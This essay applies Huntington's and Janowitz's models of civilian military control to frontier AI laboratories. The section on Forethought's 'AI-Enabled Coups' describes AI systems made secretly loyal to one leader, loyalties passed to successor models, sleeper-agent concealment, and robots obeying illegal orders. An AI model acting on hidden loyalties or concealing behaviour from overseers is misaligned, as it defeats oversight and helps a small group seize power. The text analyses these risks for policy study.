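# Huntington's and Janowitz's models of civilian control, applied to frontier AI laboratories

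## The problem of civilian control and why it is raised about AI laboratories

Civilian control of the military means that legitimate political authority has the final say over what a country's armed forces do. Since the early Cold War, when the United States kept a large standing army for the first time, scholars have argued about how states achieve it. *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and *The Professional Soldier* (1960), by the sociologist Morris Janowitz, set the terms of the argument. A few writers have recently begun to use similar language about the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they think these companies may also come to hold more power than the public can supervise.

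In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) described the difficulty in terms that teaching texts still quote. A state wants a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it but "subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize". The first demand makes the second harder, because a force able to defeat a foreign army can also remove its own government. Yet an army kept too weak for a coup may also be too weak to fight a war. Feaver treated this as a special case of the problem of how one party (the principal) can make sure that another party acting on its behalf (the agent) does what it wants, which is hard with an army because the agent is armed.

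The word "only" makes the standard demanding. Officers who would never attempt a coup can still fall short of it, for instance by starting operations that nobody approved, or by offering ministers a range of plans so narrow that they have no real choice.

Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, a US Air Force teaching text, describes two links in the chain of authority over force in a democracy. The public delegates authority to a government, and the government delegates to the military the task of providing security by force. The people higher up the chain often know less about war than the people below them, but in Feaver's reading of democratic theory they are still "rightfully in charge". Looking back at his article almost thirty years later, Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, stressed how much depends on norms. The norm he identified as putting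 the most strain on professional officers is that civilians have the right to be wrong. An engineer who thinks that a minister's decision about an AI model could end in catastrophe would find that norm at least as hard to accept as a general does.

An officer corps consists of the commissioned officers who lead a military, not the enlisted soldiers under them. In this literature, autonomy means officers' freedom to decide matters within their own field, such as training or tactics, without civilian direction. Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

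The term "civilian control" is harder to define. It does not appear in the US Constitution. According to a course reading from the National Defense University, which educates senior American officers, the structure of the government and the powers and limits of each branch put the armed forces under civilian officials. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013) raises the questions of whether the term refers only to the president and the secretary of defense, and what part the legislature has. Everyone at an AI laboratory is already a civilian, so there the term can only mean control by a legitimate public authority, and people disagree about who that authority would be.

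### Huntington's and Janowitz's answers

Huntington argued that a democracy controls its officers best by giving them autonomy in their own field in exchange for political neutrality, an arrangement he called objective control. Janowitz argued that officers stay under control when they share civilian values and keep their ties to civilian society, a view that can fairly be called the integration model.

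"Objective" and "subjective" control are both Huntington's terms, though summaries often treat the second as Janowitz's name for his own position. Huntington used "subjective control" for control that civilians gain by making the military mirror civilian society or some civilian group, and he thought badly of it. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes it as his worst case, a systematic violation of the autonomy that a professional military needs, which eventually leads to failure on the battlefield. Janowitz did not use the term for his own view, so calling his position "subjective control" describes it in his opponent's terms.

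Both positions rely on the professionalism of officers, so they are closer than their labels suggest. Feaver questioned that reliance in particular, and found neither model attractive after the Cold War. His doubt applies more strongly to AI, because armies have long had academies, oaths and courts martial, and it is much less clear what would count as professional restraint among people who train language models.

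### Why the laboratories invite the comparison

A general staff and a frontier laboratory are alike in that a small group of insiders holds a capability that outsiders cannot easily judge or match.

Matching the leading AI laboratories is largely a question of money. An article on defence procurement in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, places Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other big technology companies at the frontier and attributes their position to the cost of entry. The resources needed to train a leading model multiply by perhaps 2.4 each year, which would mean an almost fourteenfold increase in three years. According to the article, smaller developers are too far behind to compete in the short to medium term.

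The US government is mostly a customer of the frontier AI laboratories. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states might reassure one another about powerful AI, observes that in the United States companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build it, and that they remain independent of the government. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A state can raise its own army, but so far it has had to buy access to frontier models that someone else built.

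Judging the capability from outside is hard for a different reason. A buyer sees a model's outputs, while the developer knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the last update. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the resulting risk that a vendor's usage policies, update decisions or withdrawal of a service can alter what a sovereign military can decide in practice. A laboratory can have this kind of power without wanting it, through the models it already sells. Guidance for public buyers has begun to address related problems, emphasizing rights to roll back to an earlier version and evaluation before a new version goes into use.

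Palladium's *War by Other Means* (2026) raises a broader version of the worry. It argues that rulers have always needed large numbers of people to fight and work for them, which gave those people some influence over how rulers used force, and that this influence passes to the firms that make the machines as machines take over the fighting and the work. Its main example is a December 2024 assault near the town of Lyptsi, in which Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade overran Russian positions using aerial drones and armed ground vehicles, with no Ukrainians on the battlefield.

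Lyptsi is good evidence that machines can stand in for infantry, but it does little to show that manufacturers have gained a say in how armies fight. Soldiers piloted the machines remotely, within an ordinary chain of command, and most such systems still need a constant link to an operator.

### Forethought's three risk factors

The most detailed account of how control over AI could turn into control over a state is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It examines whether one person or a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to try, and identifies three developments that would raise the risk.

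The first is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. "Loyal" means only that the systems put one person's instructions ahead of anyone else's, whatever the law or the public interest requires. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. If AI systems replaced them, a leader would no longer need their consent. Forethought's military scenario shows how this could happen without anyone plotting it. During a crisis with a rival power, officials buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

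The second is hidden loyalty. A chief executive whose staff are already mostly AI systems could direct them to build the next generation so that it secretly serves him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until the armed forces were using some of them. Forethought cites "sleeper agent" experiments, in which researchers trained models to conceal a behaviour until a certain condition arose. The experiments make the mechanism credible, but they do not show that anyone has used it or that it would survive the testing a military would presumably insist on. Forethought does, however, expect detection to be very difficult where the developer is far ahead of its overseers.

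The third danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep for themselves the systems that are best at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence, and justify this on grounds of security or productivity. They might not need to overpower the whole military, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse, because an executive with the best systems could use them to plant loyalties that nobody else could find.

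All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the report, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only once governments and militaries use such systems. The report responds that many researchers and industry leaders consider such AI plausible within five or ten years, and that safeguards take time to build. It argues from scenarios and does not estimate how likely each step is.

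The loyalty scenarios are awkward for the theory of civilian control because Huntington and Janowitz both located restraint in the officer, either in his professional ethic or in the values he shares with other citizens. If a system that carries out instructions replaces the officer, that restraint is lost unless somebody has trained it into the system. A second difficulty is that the likely plotters include heads of state, whom the classical theory mostly treats as the people an army ought to obey. Closer government control of the laboratories would guard against an ambitious chief executive but give an ambitious president a better tool. This helps explain why Forethought wants more public oversight but also advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless other risks make one necessary.

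### Where a laboratory differs from an army

Laboratories are private, and their researchers are employees who can leave for a competitor, take no oath to the state and are not subject to military law. Laboratories are also funded by revenue and investment, so a government that refuses to buy from one deprives it of only one customer. A legislature that distrusts its generals, by contrast, can cut their budget, which is among the oldest instruments of civilian control.

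Several frontier AI laboratories compete with one another, whereas a national army usually has no comparable domestic rival. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with only financial and physical limits on either. Forethought considers the danger of a coup much higher if one project is alone at the frontier, so competition offers some protection. But competition also rewards haste, and a laboratory that holds back on its own may lose ground.

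The largest difference from the military case is that a president can give orders to a general but not to a laboratory. To control a laboratory, an American government has to legislate, bargain or threaten, and each of these has limits. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents in which companies set out their models' values raises First Amendment problems. During the dispute of early 2026 over military uses of Anthropic's model Claude, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The blogger jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is still unclear how the act could have applied.

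All of this could change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* treats it as an open question in the United States whether firms or the state should govern AI, whereas in China there is little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge, even where companies' interests differ from the state's. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses the circumstances in which a government might decide that a laboratory is too important to leave in private hands. If Washington made that decision, much of the difference between a laboratory and an army would disappear.

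### Earlier uses of the analogy

Applications of Huntington's or Janowitz's models to the people who run AI laboratories are hard to find. The closest is an analysis in the online journal War on the Rocks by Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches social sciences at West Point. Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟* ("Who holds the decision for war when companies' algorithms enter armies?") summarizes it in Arabic. Lipsky sees a double problem of alignment, in which the state has to keep its military in line with the constitution and now also has to keep the military's AI systems in line with human aims. He argues that armies and AI systems can both harm society and both need some independence to do their work. Both are also hard to monitor, and their overseers have to rely on how they perform in training.

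He draws on Huntington's objective control and Feaver's principal-agent theory, then compares the US Constitution with the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. In his view, Anthropic's document concentrates on values and lacks the strict rules and division of powers that tell officials who may decide what. He suggests either adding clear operating instructions to the models the military uses, or having military experts and developers write a separate framework for training military models. He takes his example of oversight from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which placed nuclear weapons development under a civilian commission and a congressional committee.

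In Lipsky's analysis, however, the agent is the AI system inside the armed forces. He treats laboratory staff as suppliers and as co-authors of the rules, not as a body of professionals whom somebody has to control.

Other writers refer to civilian control without using the theory. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Peter Wildeford calls it an entirely defensible principle that private companies should not restrict lawful military uses of their products. Raytheon, for example, does not choose the targets for its missiles, and he regards the military's authority over its own tools as fundamental to civilian control of the armed forces. This view treats the laboratory as a contractor. The government exercises authority over it through the military, which is the body that civilian control is meant to restrain in the classical theory.

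Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon*, an essay on the same dispute, comes closer to treating laboratory staff as something like officers. Its author, who has written a book on the firm's place in a democracy, compares the engineer who can decline to build something to the officer who can refuse an unlawful order. He argues that democracies are resilient because they have many such people, who are independent of one another and guided by their own personal and professional ethics. He also argues that a company is responsible to the constitutional order as a whole before any administration.

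The pairing is suggestive, but it rests on refusal, which is only a small part of what Huntington or Janowitz asked of an officer. Feaver's standard also requires the engineer to build what a legitimate authority has asked for and to avoid work it has not authorised. The essay does not explain who would issue such instructions to a laboratory, or why its engineers would feel bound by them. So far, those who compare laboratories to officer corps have not worked out the analogy.

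## Huntington's case for autonomy in exchange for political neutrality

Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* responded to a change in American strategy. Before the Second World War, the United States had planned to mobilise once a war began. Deterring the Soviet Union required large standing forces and many career officers to command them. Huntington later argued in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963) that this called for new methods of civilian control. *The Soldier and the State* aimed to "maximize military security at the least sacrifice to other social values" (quoted in Nix, 2011, *American Civil-Military Relations*).

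Huntington thought the main problem in a modern state was "the relation of the expert to the politician", rather than coups. Desch (1999) quotes this line in *Civilian Control of the Military*. In his 1960s encyclopedia entry *Civil-Military Relations*, Huntington compares officers with diplomats, civil servants, scientists and economists, who also know things that their political superiors do not. He considered the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the Roman emperors, a poor parallel.

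### What makes an officer a professional

Huntington defined a profession by its expertise, responsibility and corporateness. An officer's expertise is the "management of violence", by which Huntington meant organising an armed force, planning its operations and directing it in battle. A rifleman uses violence and an army surgeon treats its results, but neither manages it, so he reserved the term "professional" for the officer corps.

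Responsibility means that officers owe their skill to society, their client. Someone who sold the same skill to the highest bidder would be a mercenary. Corporateness is officers' sense of belonging to one body that sets its own standards, controls who may join and disciplines its members. For example, a president cannot promote a promising lieutenant straight to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services.

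Huntington thought that officers with all three marks first appeared in the nineteenth century. According to his encyclopedia entry, mercenary captains raised companies of men for hire until the late seventeenth century, when they were replaced by aristocrats, mostly chosen with little regard for training or talent. On 6 August 1808, a Prussian decree opened officer ranks to anyone with the necessary education, professional knowledge, courage and perception. Over the following century, Prussia added educational requirements for entry, promotion by achievement, a war academy and a general staff. Other European states copied these measures, many of them after Prussia had beaten the Danes, the Austrians and the French.

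Huntington also believed that long military service gives officers a common outlook, which he called the military mind. An officer's job is to prepare for attack, so he tends to assume that conflict is permanent, to put the group before the individual and to want more weapons than politicians will pay for. Huntington summed up this outlook as "conservative realism" and held that officers who share it value obedience above every other military virtue. He did not think it warlike, and says in his encyclopedia entry that officers have mostly had a restraining influence on foreign policy and that civilian movements have been far keener on war.

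### Why "civilian power" is the power of one group

Huntington used the term subjective control for the most obvious way to control an army, which is to give civilians as much power over it as possible. He objected that civilians belong to groups whose interests may differ more from each other than from the military's, and that people who speak of *the* civilian interest are usually describing their own. In practice, then, increasing civilian power means increasing the power of whichever civilians are asking for it. He identified three historical forms of subjective control.

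One form was control by a governmental institution. In seventeenth-century England, the army belonged to the Crown, and Parliament wanted control of it. The king's ministers and the members of Parliament were all civilians, so the dispute was over which civilians would control the army. The settlement of 1688–89 left the Crown in command and gave Parliament authority over money and discipline.

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, social classes on the European continent competed for control of the military. Aristocrats held most commissions, and a rising middle class wanted an army that reflected its own interests. Each class could present its dominance of the officer corps as the proper form of civilian control.

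The most familiar kind of civilian control in Huntington's time was control by constitutional form, which equates civilian control with democracy and military control with dictatorship. Huntington rejected this equation because civilian dictators had kept their armies under very tight control. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both built large armed forces under the secret police, and communist parties placed political officers alongside military commanders.

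All three forms work by "civilianizing the military, making it the mirror of the state", as Huntington puts it in a passage quoted in *Huntington in Canada*. He thought this harmful for two reasons. When an army reflects one civilian group, rival groups try to take control of it, which draws officers into the conflicts that civilian control should keep them out of. The army also fights less well, because officers rise by having the right allies or opinions. Until the nineteenth century, though, rulers had no alternative, because there was no separate body of professional officers with whom to make a different bargain.

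### How autonomy is supposed to produce obedience

Huntington's argument for this bargain, which he called objective control, begins with specialisation. In eighteenth-century America, he observed, an ordinary farmer had most of the skills of a soldier, and a leading citizen could easily learn to command an army. A century later, learning to command took a whole career. An officer who has spent thirty years mastering it has had little time to master anything else, so he is incompetent in diplomacy, public finance and party politics. Huntington expected a professional to recognise this limit, guard his own field jealously and accept orders on matters outside it.

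Civilians therefore decide whether to fight, for what purpose and at what cost, while officers decide how. Senior officers, in Huntington's account, have a duty to state what the country's security requires, advise on the military consequences of a proposed policy and carry out whatever the politicians decide. A general may argue for ten more divisions, but he has no say in whether the money would be better spent on schools. Risa Brooks (2020) points out in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* that Huntington wanted officers to keep political considerations out of their analysis as well as their conduct, and to offer military options only after civilians had told them clearly what they wanted. Huntington admits in his own encyclopedia entry that politicians often cannot be that clear, since much of their skill lies in putting off decisions and blurring commitments.

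Huntington next argues that politicians who want an obedient army have a selfish motive for leaving officers alone in their own field. If ministers hand out promotions to their friends, an ambitious colonel will cultivate ministers. If other officers promote him for doing the job well, he will try to meet the standards of his profession, the most important of which is obedience. On this reasoning, interference weakens those standards, which are the main thing keeping the army loyal.

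Professional officers also obey impartially. Huntington writes that a professional officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that secures legitimate authority, a passage Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, calls the keystone of the model. Objective control achieves this, in Huntington's phrase, by "militarizing the military, making them the tool of the state". Such an army avoids the political quarrels that come with mirroring society, and it works equally well for whichever party won the last election, so it gives no party much of an advantage over its rivals.

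The most attractive feature of Huntington's theory is its claim that the measures that make an army better at war also make it more obedient. Subjective control makes a country choose between a safe army and a strong one, because it makes the army safe by weakening it or filling it with political allies. Objective control removes officers' political power without reducing their ability to fight.

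Atkinson, a professor of law, objects that readiness to serve *any* legitimate government sounds suspiciously like Nazi leaders' defence at Nuremberg that they had followed orders. He argues that professionals also have a duty to stop their clients from abusing professional expertise, and that Huntington omitted this duty. Huntington thought that Hitler had ruined the German officer corps, so he could reply that the Nazis broke the bargain by destroying its autonomy. But that reply leaves open what an officer should do when a lawful government leaves his autonomy intact and orders him to help with a crime.

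### One civilian at the top

The bargain also requires a single chain of command headed by a civilian. When two civilian authorities disagree, an officer who answers to both has to choose between them, and that choice is political even if he wants to stay neutral. In his encyclopedia entry, Huntington contrasted Britain, where the cabinet leads both the executive and the legislature, with the United States, where the president and Congress share control of the armed forces. He concluded that American generals have to be more political than British ones.

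In Desch's summary of this part of the argument, officers can also profit from divisions among civilians by playing them off against each other and gaining more freedom than either side would have allowed. Huntington listed occasions when Congress had voted a service more money than the president wanted, including funds for a larger air force in 1948 and 1949 and for the Marine Corps in 1955. Partly for this reason, Huntington held in his 1956 article *Civilian Control and the Constitution* that the American Constitution obstructs civilian control in the twentieth century.

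Huntington preferred a pattern of organisation he called "balanced", in which a civilian secretary sits between the president and the senior officer, and the officer has authority only over military matters. He credited its rationale to the American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan and the British writer Spenser Wilkinson.

### The two imperatives and the Cold War

Huntington saw two pressures on every army. The functional imperative comes from threats to a country's security, which determine how strong its forces need to be. The societal imperative comes from the country's institutions and beliefs, which limit the kind of forces it will tolerate. An army shaped only by society's values may be unable to fight, while society may refuse to support one shaped only by security threats.

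The Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*, an essay on the book, divides the societal imperative into a country's constitutional structure and its dominant ideology. Huntington considered conservatism and fascism favourable to the military and Marxism and liberalism hostile to it, and he identified liberalism as the dominant ideology of the United States. Since he believed that neither the Constitution nor American liberalism had changed in any important way, he had to attribute every change in the size or control of American forces to changes in the foreign threat.

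This made Huntington pessimistic about the Cold War. Liberal America had cut its forces almost to nothing when danger was low, a policy he called extirpation. When danger was high, it had rebuilt the army along liberal lines until the army lost its specifically military character, which he called transmutation. According to the same essay, transmutation could work for a world war lasting a few years, but Huntington doubted that it could work for a contest with the Soviet Union that might last for decades. Either the threat or American liberalism would have to weaken, and since he did not expect the Soviet threat to weaken, he recommended that Americans become more conservative.

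The book ends by praising West Point, the US Army's academy, as a place of "ordered serenity" whose parts accept their subordination to the whole. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1977) took the passage as evidence that Huntington's premises were undemocratic. Atkinson finds it paradoxical that Huntington begins by offering any society, whatever its values, a way to control its soldiers, but ends by hoping that civilians will adopt the soldiers' values.

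Huntington's forecast failed. Feaver has pointed out that the United States outlasted the Soviet Union without giving up liberalism, and that American society probably became even more individualistic over the same period. This is strong evidence against Huntington's claims about ideology, but weaker evidence against the bargain between politicians and officers, which does not require the public to hold particular political beliefs.

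### Upton, Palmer and the citizen-soldier

American officers had been arguing about professionalism for decades before Huntington wrote about it. Brooks traces the dispute to two generals. Emory Upton, writing in the nineteenth century, thought the country's military history showed the dangers of lacking a standing professional force. He admired Prussia and wanted the army to have authority over military operations. John McCauley Palmer replied during the Second World War that a professional monopoly on command would break with American tradition. He thought the country should rely, as George Washington had, on citizen-soldiers with close ties to the society they defended.

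Huntington sided with Upton, and his history of the American officer corps supports Upton's view of what a professional needs. He argued that the army became professional in the decades after the Civil War because it was physically, socially and intellectually cut off from civilian life. *Democracy at Arms* challenges this with a 1980 article by the historian John Gates, who checked where officers had served. Between 1867 and 1897, from 17 to 44 per cent of the officers on duty in established commands were in the Department of the East or its equivalent, the most settled region of the country. Many others were in cities such as Chicago and San Francisco, and Gates found a good deal of social contact with civilians. His figures don't show how professional these officers were, but they make it hard to believe that isolation made them professional.

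The book's praise of Prussia struck some early reviewers as a glorification of militarism, but its arguments have since become close to official doctrine. Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College whom Brooks quotes, wrote that soldiers have been "raised on Huntingtonian logic" since their time as junior lieutenants. According to a review from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, most military professionals still take their understanding of the subject from Huntington.

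### Whether the argument is circular

Huntington claimed that professionalism keeps officers out of politics. But he also treated staying out of politics as part of being a professional. If that is what the word means, the claim is true by definition and explains nothing. A defender could say that any general who meddled in politics was not a true professional, so no case could count against the theory.

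Brooks, who builds on earlier work by Feaver and Erika Seeler, thinks the circle also does practical harm. Officers who learn that professionals are apolitical, and who know they are professionals, may conclude that nothing they do can be political. In her example, a general who resigns in protest at a president's decision may see this as a matter of conscience and fail to notice that he has made the policy harder to pursue by stirring up public opposition.

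Comparison with other professions gives little support to Huntington's case for neutrality, because doctors comment publicly on health policy and lawyers on constitutional questions without anyone thinking them less professional. Brooks adds that Huntington wrote when sociologists viewed the professions favorably. By the 1970s many of them had come to see professions as groups that also protect their status and market position, and the sociologist Andrew Abbott later described how professions compete for control over fields of work. If professions normally behave this way, political neutrality does not follow from being a profession, and Huntington needed a further argument for it.

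The best reply to the charge of circularity is to measure professionalism by features unrelated to politics, such as those in Huntington's account of Prussia: educational requirements for entry, specialised schools, promotion by examination and achievement, and a planning staff. A historian could score officer corps on these features and then check separately how often each corps interfered in government. The theory could then be shown to be false, so it would no longer be circular.

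It also makes some cases awkward for the theory, including several that Huntington reported himself. He wrote in his encyclopedia entry that Latin American officers became more professional, more middle-class and more in favour of reform in the early twentieth century, and that this led to a new period of military intervention from the 1930s. The German officer corps, which inherited the Prussian model, played a significant but less open part in politics and a leading part in running the First World War.

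Huntington answered that the main causes of intervention lie in politics, not in the military. Germany's monarchy and parliament had conflicting claims to authority, and most Latin American states lacked strong political institutions. He called legitimate and effective institutions "the first requirement for civilian control". This is plausible, but if armies obey where institutions are strong and intervene where they are weak, professionalism explains less of their behavior, and it is hard to tell how much it adds. A fair test would compare more and less professional armies under similar governments, but the cases in his entry mostly do not allow that.

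The political scientist Samuel Finer went further in *The Man on Horseback* (1962), which Huntington discusses in the same entry. Finer argued that professionalism can push officers into politics. They may come to see themselves as servants of the state and not of the government in power, or put military security above everything else. They may also resent orders to police their own citizens. To stay out of politics, Finer thought, they need a separate belief in the principle of civilian control. A defender of Huntington could count that belief as part of professionalism, but this would make the argument circular again. If the belief is separate, the bargain depends on a conviction that officers must acquire from something other than autonomy.

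## Janowitz's case for integrating soldiers into civilian society

In *The Professional Soldier*, published two years before Finer's book, Janowitz suggested that officers could acquire such a conviction from their ties to civilian society. He had invited Huntington to a 1953 meeting of scholars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on how to study the armed forces, but the two approached the subject differently. Huntington built his theory from history and political thought, while Janowitz, a sociologist, collected data on American officers and asked how their work, backgrounds and opinions were changing.

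### What Janowitz found among American officers

For *The Professional Soldier* (1960), Janowitz gathered data on 760 generals and admirals, surveyed 576 officers at the Pentagon and interviewed more than 100 senior officers. The Australian Army's reading-list entry for the book gives a total of over 1,500, slightly more than these figures suggest. He also used content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, which he had practised on German radio propaganda for American intelligence during the Second World War. He focused on military leaders and officers likely to join them soon, so the book is a better guide to the senior officers who advise presidents than to junior officers.

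Harries-Jenkins (1990), in *The Concept of Military Professionalism*, counted Janowitz's five working hypotheses among the most significant ideas in the early study of the military as a profession. The hypotheses concerned how officers exercise authority, how their skills compare with those of civilians, which parts of society they come from, what careers lead to high command and how they form their political views.

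Janowitz saw commanders relying less on orders backed by discipline and more on persuasion. He gave part of the reason in *Sociology and the Military Establishment* (1959). In an extract reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he writes that traditional military leaders now have to share power with experts, on questions of organisation and human relations as well as technical ones. A commander who depends on missile technicians cannot do their work for them, and harsher orders will not help them repair a faulty guidance system.

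The same technology brought military skills closer to civilian ones. New weapons needed technicians with civilian kinds of training, and a permanent force needed managers. *The Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking*, an essay on the book for Australian officers, describes the three types of officer that Janowitz distinguished. The heroic leader values honour, tradition and decisive battle. The military manager consults others when there is time and weighs the immediate mission against longer-term goals. The military technologist is a specialist interested mainly in his own technical field. Janowitz thought that an army needs all three, in proportions that vary with rank.

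After the Second World War, officers' social backgrounds also came to resemble those of the American population more closely. Janowitz found that senior officers who adapted quickly and advanced military thinking had often followed unusual careers, spending time in universities, in international posts or outside their own specialism.

Janowitz divided officers into absolutists and pragmatists according to what they thought force was for. Absolutists believed that wars should end in total victory and that the military existed only to fight them. Pragmatists wanted to fit the use or threat of force to a political aim, and thought that using too much could be as self-defeating as using too little. In the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur pressed for total victory, while his successor, Matthew Ridgway, pursued limited objectives that would help hold America's alliances together. Janowitz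 traced the division to the Second World War. Officers who regarded the war in Europe as a measured success tended to become pragmatists, and those who regarded it as a failure, absolutists.

In the preface to *The Professional Soldier*, Janowitz describes the military as a pressure group with immense resources and deep internal divisions that mirrored the disagreements among civilians. He thought officers influenced the government but had not merged with other leaders into a single national establishment. They pressed for larger budgets without embarrassment and were much more restrained on other political matters. In his judgement, civilian control was intact and officers accepted it. Where the military had too much say in policy, he usually blamed civilian leaders for failing to do their part.

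### Why soldiers would not become civilians

Janowitz argued in the bulletin that these trends would not eventually turn armies into ordinary bureaucracies, because combat limits the process.

No country can count on winning a nuclear war with the first exchange of fire, so it needs people who will obey military authority and keep fighting afterwards. Deterrence, which prevents war by threatening retaliation, requires much the same kind of people. It may make diplomacy part of a general's job, but the threat works only if an enemy believes that the force behind it can fight.

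Janowitz also expected officers to keep rejecting the engineer as their model, however much they respected engineers. Their ideal was still the strategic commander, motivated by patriotism rather than money. Janowitz quoted the military historian S. L. A. Marshall, who had heard people in the Second World War boast that they were treating the fighting like a great engineering job. Marshall replied that it was nothing like that for the men who had to fight.

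Janowitz acknowledged that much of the bulletin was hypotheses based on his own experience, because there was so little published research. Its account of these limits is therefore an informed judgement, and the survey data in the later book do not directly test it.

### The constabulary force

Janowitz thought nuclear weapons had changed the purpose of an army, making it more important to prevent war than to win it. They exposed civilians to roughly the same danger as soldiers, and a local clash between the superpowers could escalate until it destroyed them both. Generals could no longer promise victory in the old sense, since a country might win every battle and still be annihilated. Janowitz even saw a growing "military pacifism" among officers, as the horrors of modern war forced them to think about the political consequences of violence.

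Janowitz proposed that the military become what he called a constabulary force. In the book's epilogue, quoted in an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, he defined this as a force "continuously prepared to act, committed to the minimum use of force" and aiming at "viable international relations, rather than victory".

Each part of the definition addresses the danger of nuclear war. Deterrence must be continuous, so the American cycle of mobilising for a war and disbanding afterwards could not provide it. Using minimum force reduces the risk that a small conflict will grow. A viable settlement gives the other side a reason to stop fighting, which matters a great deal if it still has nuclear weapons.

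By "constabulary," Janowitz meant that soldiers should give up the sharp division between peacetime and wartime and regard themselves as always on duty, as the essay for Australian officers explains. He did not want them to become police officers, although the word can suggest that. In a later article, written during the détente between the nuclear powers, he conceded that the book had "vaguely expressed" the idea, and he set out to extend it.

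In the book's preface, Janowitz hoped that the constabulary force would give officers "a new rationale for civilian political control". Under Huntington's division of labour, civilians decide whether to fight and officers decide how. In a nuclear crisis, however, how a country fights can determine whether the war stays limited. An admiral enforcing a blockade makes a military decision when he chooses how close his ships come to an enemy submarine, but that decision could start the war his government is trying to avoid. An officer who understands this has a professional reason to want political direction during an operation as well as before it.

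But the same role gives officers more political influence. Janowitz observed in the bulletin that their technical knowledge and prestige were drawing them into areas that politicians had recently kept for themselves. A force that is always active, and whose smallest movements have diplomatic effects, gives its commanders many more chances to shape policy than one that waits in barracks for a war. Janowitz therefore needed to explain what would keep such officers obedient.

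### How integration keeps officers under control

Like everyone in this debate, Janowitz relied partly on laws and the authority of elected leaders. His own contribution was the argument that officers would obey those leaders more reliably if they remained part of civilian society.

Janowitz's case begins with recruitment. He thought the aristocrats who once dominated western Europe's armies had resisted social change. A corps that recruits widely is less likely to defend the interests of one class. Its members, who have parents, friends and former classmates in ordinary civilian life, are also less likely to regard civilians as strangers who do not deserve their loyalty.

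Janowitz also saw education as part of this integration. He wanted officers to be competent at fighting and to learn about politics. The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* (2020), a talk by Suzanne Nielsen of West Point, quotes his recommendation that political-military education "should start in the military academy" and continue at higher levels. Under his plan, tactical training would always be connected to the requirements of international relations. Study and secondments outside the military would also bring officers into contact with people who thought differently from them.

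According to the Australian essay, Janowitz rejected the belief that officers are apolitical and held that senior officers take part in politics without being partisan. On this view, a general may explain how moving a division to a border will look to an ally, but he may not help one party use the move in an election. Huntington also wanted generals to advise, but he worried that political considerations would enter their military analysis. Janowitz worried about the quality of advice that left those considerations out.

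Honour also mattered, because shared values alone do not make anyone accept hardship or give up an advantage. Janowitz believed that even in a society devoted to profit, the military remained oriented to duty and honour and had largely kept its tradition of public service. An officer who thinks of himself as a public servant has a reason to obey an order he disagrees with when nobody is watching.

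Finally, Kirley's *The progressive convergence of the military and policing ethos in post-millennial Canada* attributes to Janowitz the view that the civilian sector must set the military's professional standards. Huntington, by contrast, left those standards to the officer corps and expected obedience to follow.

Besides directing the military, Janowitz's civilian leaders had to keep officers from becoming frustrated, rigid or convinced that the country was treating them unjustly, a duty that Huntington's theory mostly leaves out. Janowitz feared that officers might mistake technical knowledge for political expertise and look for a comprehensive ideology to explain their difficulties, and that their frustration could disrupt politics. The worry is plausible because officers train to win wars but can spend decades working to prevent them.

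It is hard to test whether integration into civilian society leads soldiers to accept civilian control. Janowitz found officers who accepted civilian control and whose backgrounds and skills were becoming more like those of civilians. Those findings fit his theory, but they also fit Huntington's point that armies obey where political institutions are strong.

### The citizen-soldier

Janowitz's proposals drew on an old ideal, the citizen who takes up arms when his country needs him and then goes home. Palmer had appealed to this ideal in arguing against Upton's professional army. In this tradition, service keeps the army close to the people and teaches citizens what they owe to one another. Janowitz's theory belongs to what political theorists call civic republicanism, which values active participation in public life. Huntington's is closer to a liberal view, in which the army's main job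 is to protect citizens while they get on with their lives.

Janowitz traced the ideal's history in a 1976 article on military institutions and citizenship. According to *Commentary on: Military Institutions and Citizenship in Western Societies*, he linked the rise and fall of mass armies to wider social and political change. Military service was integral to citizenship in the nineteenth century, but from the 1960s conscript armies began to turn into smaller volunteer forces.

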